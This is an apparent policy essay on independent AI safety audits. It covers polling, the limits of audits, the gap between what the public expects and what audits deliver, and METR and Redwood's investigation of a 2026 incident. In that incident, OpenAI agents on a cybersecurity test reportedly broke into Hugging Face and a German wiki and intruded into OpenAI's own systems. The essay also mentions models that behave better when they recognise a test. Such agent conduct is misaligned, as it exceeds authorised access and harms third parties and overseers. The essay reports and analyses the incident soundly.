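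The figures of 72 and 89 percent do not show that support rose in a year. Verasight asked people whether they liked a single proposal and mentioned no cost or alternative, which makes it easy to agree. A question that offers alternatives is a harder test. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a poll that gave Republican voters three options, conducted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Mandatory testing was chosen by 71 percent, voluntary testing by companies by 17 percent, and no testing before release by 12 percent. Support of around 70 percent is still very high, particularly in a party whose president opposes "any form of robust regulation".

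None of these polls defined "independent". A supporter of independent review might picture a government laboratory, a university or an accounting firm, and might not count an auditor chosen by the developer. Respondents don't want to leave the matter to the industry. In the Verasight poll, 43 percent thought that industry-drafted rules mainly served the companies, and 9 percent thought they mainly protected the public. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked who should decide how such AI develops. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, ahead of the companies that build it.

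All three polls on testing also came before the public learned in late July that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so they can't show whether that incident increased demand for outside checks. Support on Verasight's question was already at 89 percent, which leaves little room for an increase.

### Which fears an audit covers

| Fear | What an audit can check | What it leaves open |
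|---|---|---|
| Criminals misusing AI | Which dangerous abilities a model has, and how well its safeguards resist attack | What people do with models that anyone can download and alter |
| AI acting against instructions | How often this happens in tests, and whether the developer would notice | Very rare behaviour, and models that behave better when they recognise a test |
| Theft of personal data | Who can reach the data, and whether an attacker can extract it | Copies of the same data held by other companies |
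| Harm to children and emotional dependence | How a chatbot answers a child in distress, and whether it discourages lonely users from leaving | Whether millions of users become lonelier over several years |
| Job losses | Almost nothing | How many employers replace staff, and what happens to those people |
| Concentrated power | Who in the company can approve or halt a release | Whether a few companies should have so much influence |
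| Loss of skills | Almost nothing | Whether pupils and professionals stop practising what AI can do for them |

The first four rows match the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover. They count addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm as social risks, but not the loss of skills.

An auditor examines a product and the company behind it, but unemployment depends on the decisions of thousands of employers who use many products. Every one of those products could pass a strict safety audit and still put people out of work. A clean audit might even speed this up, since employers would have one less reason to hesitate before replacing staff.

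The two concerns that rose sharply in Pew's October survey are also mostly outside the scope of a safety audit. An auditor could verify a developer's figures for electricity and water use, but this would be a separate job requiring different experts. An AI tutor might never give a child a harmful answer but still leave pupils worse at arithmetic, and only a study of the pupils would reveal that.

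The fear that AI is moving too fast is a partial exception. An audit alone doesn't slow development, but it could if a developer had to wait for the auditor's findings before releasing a model or using it to build the next one. Amodei's plan for legislation includes such a waiting period.

Safety audits are the wrong response to fears about AI's effect on jobs or schools, which call for employment policy, competition law or educational research. Politicians who promise audits in response may also leave people feeling misled if they later discover that nobody examined what worried them.

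### Trust that follows the findings

Brundage and colleagues want audits to give people "justified confidence", including people who strongly distrust AI companies. This is different from reassurance, which makes people feel better whether or not they have reason to, so a good audit regime should make people trust some systems less.

Imagine 100 AI systems, half of which meet a sensible safety standard. People know that half do, but not which half. Auditors pass 90 percent of the systems that meet the standard and, by mistake, 20 percent of those that don't.

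| Audit result | Sound systems | Unsound systems | Chance that a system with this result is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Fail | 5 | 40 | 11% |

Before the audits, people could reasonably give each system a 50 percent chance of being sound. Afterwards, they should trust the 55 that passed much more and the 45 that failed much less. The average chance across all 100 is still 50 percent, because the audits sorted the systems without changing any of them. Average trust should rise only if developers then fix or withdraw the bad systems, or if people were too pessimistic to begin with.

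If lenient auditors instead pass 95 percent of the systems, sound and unsound alike, a system that passes still has a 50 percent chance of being sound, the same as before the audit. But a public that sees 95 passes and 5 failures may well feel more comfortable than one that sees 45 failures. A government that judged its audit scheme by whether people trusted AI more would therefore tend to prefer the lenient auditors.

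Pollsters could learn more by asking how much people trust particular products. If people trust a product that failed its audit as much as one that passed, the findings aren't reaching them or they don't believe the auditors. Gallup finds that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, and that this trust has declined. Where businesses deserve this distrust, auditors have no reason to correct it.

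### The expectations gap

A financial auditor who approves a company's accounts gives "reasonable assurance", meaning a high level of confidence, but not certainty, that the accounts contain no error or fraud large enough to mislead an investor. The auditor checks samples and does not promise that the company is well run or will survive. Many people have long taken a clean report as a guarantee, and they question the auditors' work when the company collapses. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public expects from an audit and what it delivers.

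Sometimes the public expects more than any audit can deliver, and a clearer explanation would help. But audits can also fall short of expectations because the auditor was careless, or because the profession's standards require less than the public could reasonably expect. Auditors have an interest in blaming the public. The US audit regulator found many poorly supported audits in 2023, which shows that investors can be right to expect better.

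The gap could easily be wider in AI. Accountants broadly agree on what accurate accounts look like, while AI auditors are still working out how to measure some of the most serious risks. People also want more certainty than an auditor can give. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until somebody proves it safe. Testing can't prove this, because even thousands of clean results don't rule out rare failures.

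Headlines make the problem worse by leaving out caveats. In its March 2026 review, METR accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but had reservations about the argument behind that conclusion. A reporter might shorten this to "Independent experts find Claude is safe". Auditors can't write the headlines, but they can state the limits of their work in the same sentence as the verdict, so that anyone who quotes the verdict alone has to cut the limits deliberately. They can also use the first page to list what they did not examine, so that hurried readers see it.

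### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not realise this until a week later. It then asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The two organisations published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

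This was closer to an accident investigation than an audit, because the harm had already happened. But Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger a new review of the company, and this case is a good test of what the public can learn from such a review.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI let them talk to its staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the raw chain of thought. METR took no payment. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the investigators agreed to answer seven questions and that OpenAI had the right to redact their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

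Six days is short even compared with the few weeks that the lowest assurance level requires. The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, so they used AI to analyse them, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned this could weaken the investigation. Much of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. A model that misread or excused the agents' behaviour could have misled the investigators without their noticing.

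The investigation still established that about 700 agents had joined the attack and which model was behind most of the activity. It also found that the agents, in their written reasoning, mostly gave a purpose other than stealing the answers to the test, which news reports had often described as the motive for the break-in.

The unanswered questions are at least as important. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's member of the team, lists them in a summary of the report. The agreement with OpenAI excluded:

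- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the agents had compromised computer systems;
- whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly;
- whether its planned repairs would be effective.

Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. However, the agents had begun behaving similarly during training in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it.

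Somebody deciding whether to trust OpenAI would need answers to most of these excluded questions. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that one of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. The public might reasonably ask why the warning had not reached those leaders in a form they could use, but only OpenAI has examined that question. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped to validate its key findings. This offers some reassurance about the facts but much less about the company's judgement.

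OpenAI accurately describes the METR and Redwood work as an independent investigation of "model alignment issues". Many readers will remember only the words "independent investigation" and assume that outsiders examined the company. METR itself had asked for more in July, when, according to The Decoder, it urged companies to have their most serious incidents investigated in greater depth, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what had driven the misbehaviour and how training had produced it.

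### Whether audits mainly protect the companies

Some critics object that audits calm the public while companies keep deciding what to build. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in the 1990s that audits can become rituals that comfort people without telling them much. An AI audit usually examines a system that a company has already chosen to develop. The auditor may find that its safeguards are weak, but rarely asks whether anyone should build it.

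Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint about the Hugging Face incident. She blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices, and thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Her complaint has some force because the terms of METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour but excluded OpenAI's safeguards. The public was therefore bound to learn more about the models than about the company, however good the report was. Some readers who discussed the report online went further and said that OpenAI had gained good publicity from an independent investigation while keeping control of it.

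The reply is that critics need evidence, and audits supply evidence they would not otherwise have. Greenblatt and his colleagues called OpenAI's release of the transcripts "an excellent precedent". In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's own report, which mostly confirmed what people already knew, but found METR's astonishing. PBS linked the new reports to renewed alarm and calls for regulation. Campaigners had earlier used the face-analysis audits to argue that Amazon should stop selling the technology to the police.

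So far, little evidence suggests that outside scrutiny has made the public complacent. Americans' views of AI were more negative in October, less than two months after METR's report, though most had probably never heard of the report. People also don't seem to treat audits as a substitute for stronger powers. In the Verasight poll, 89 percent supported independent review and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system, so at least 69 percent supported both. A legislature might still pass an audit law because it is easier to pass than a law that could stop a release, and then tell voters it had dealt with the problem. Opinion polls would not detect that kind of complacency.

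The objection is strongest when a company decides whether an investigation takes place and what it covers. After the Hugging Face incident, Democratic congressmen Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. In September, after news emerged that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki, Fortune (2026) reported that Ryan said OpenAI had refused to answer. METR's team could not have answered the congressmen either, because its terms did not cover other incidents. An agreement that let legislators or the victim of an attack add a few questions would have made the findings more useful to OpenAI's critics, at little extra cost.

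Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, argued for rules that do not depend on a company choosing to invite outsiders in, according to MINT Research. Khlaaf rejects the usual argument for limiting access, that it would expose trade secrets. She told a reporter, in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, that nuclear and aviation companies also have trade secrets but still let safety assessors see their systems. The auditors promised under the White House accord will report to committees of the companies' boards, so the public may not see their findings.

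A legal duty to report incidents would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that the public learns anything. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to tell the AI Office about serious incidents within 15 days, and about the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki, but would not say when.
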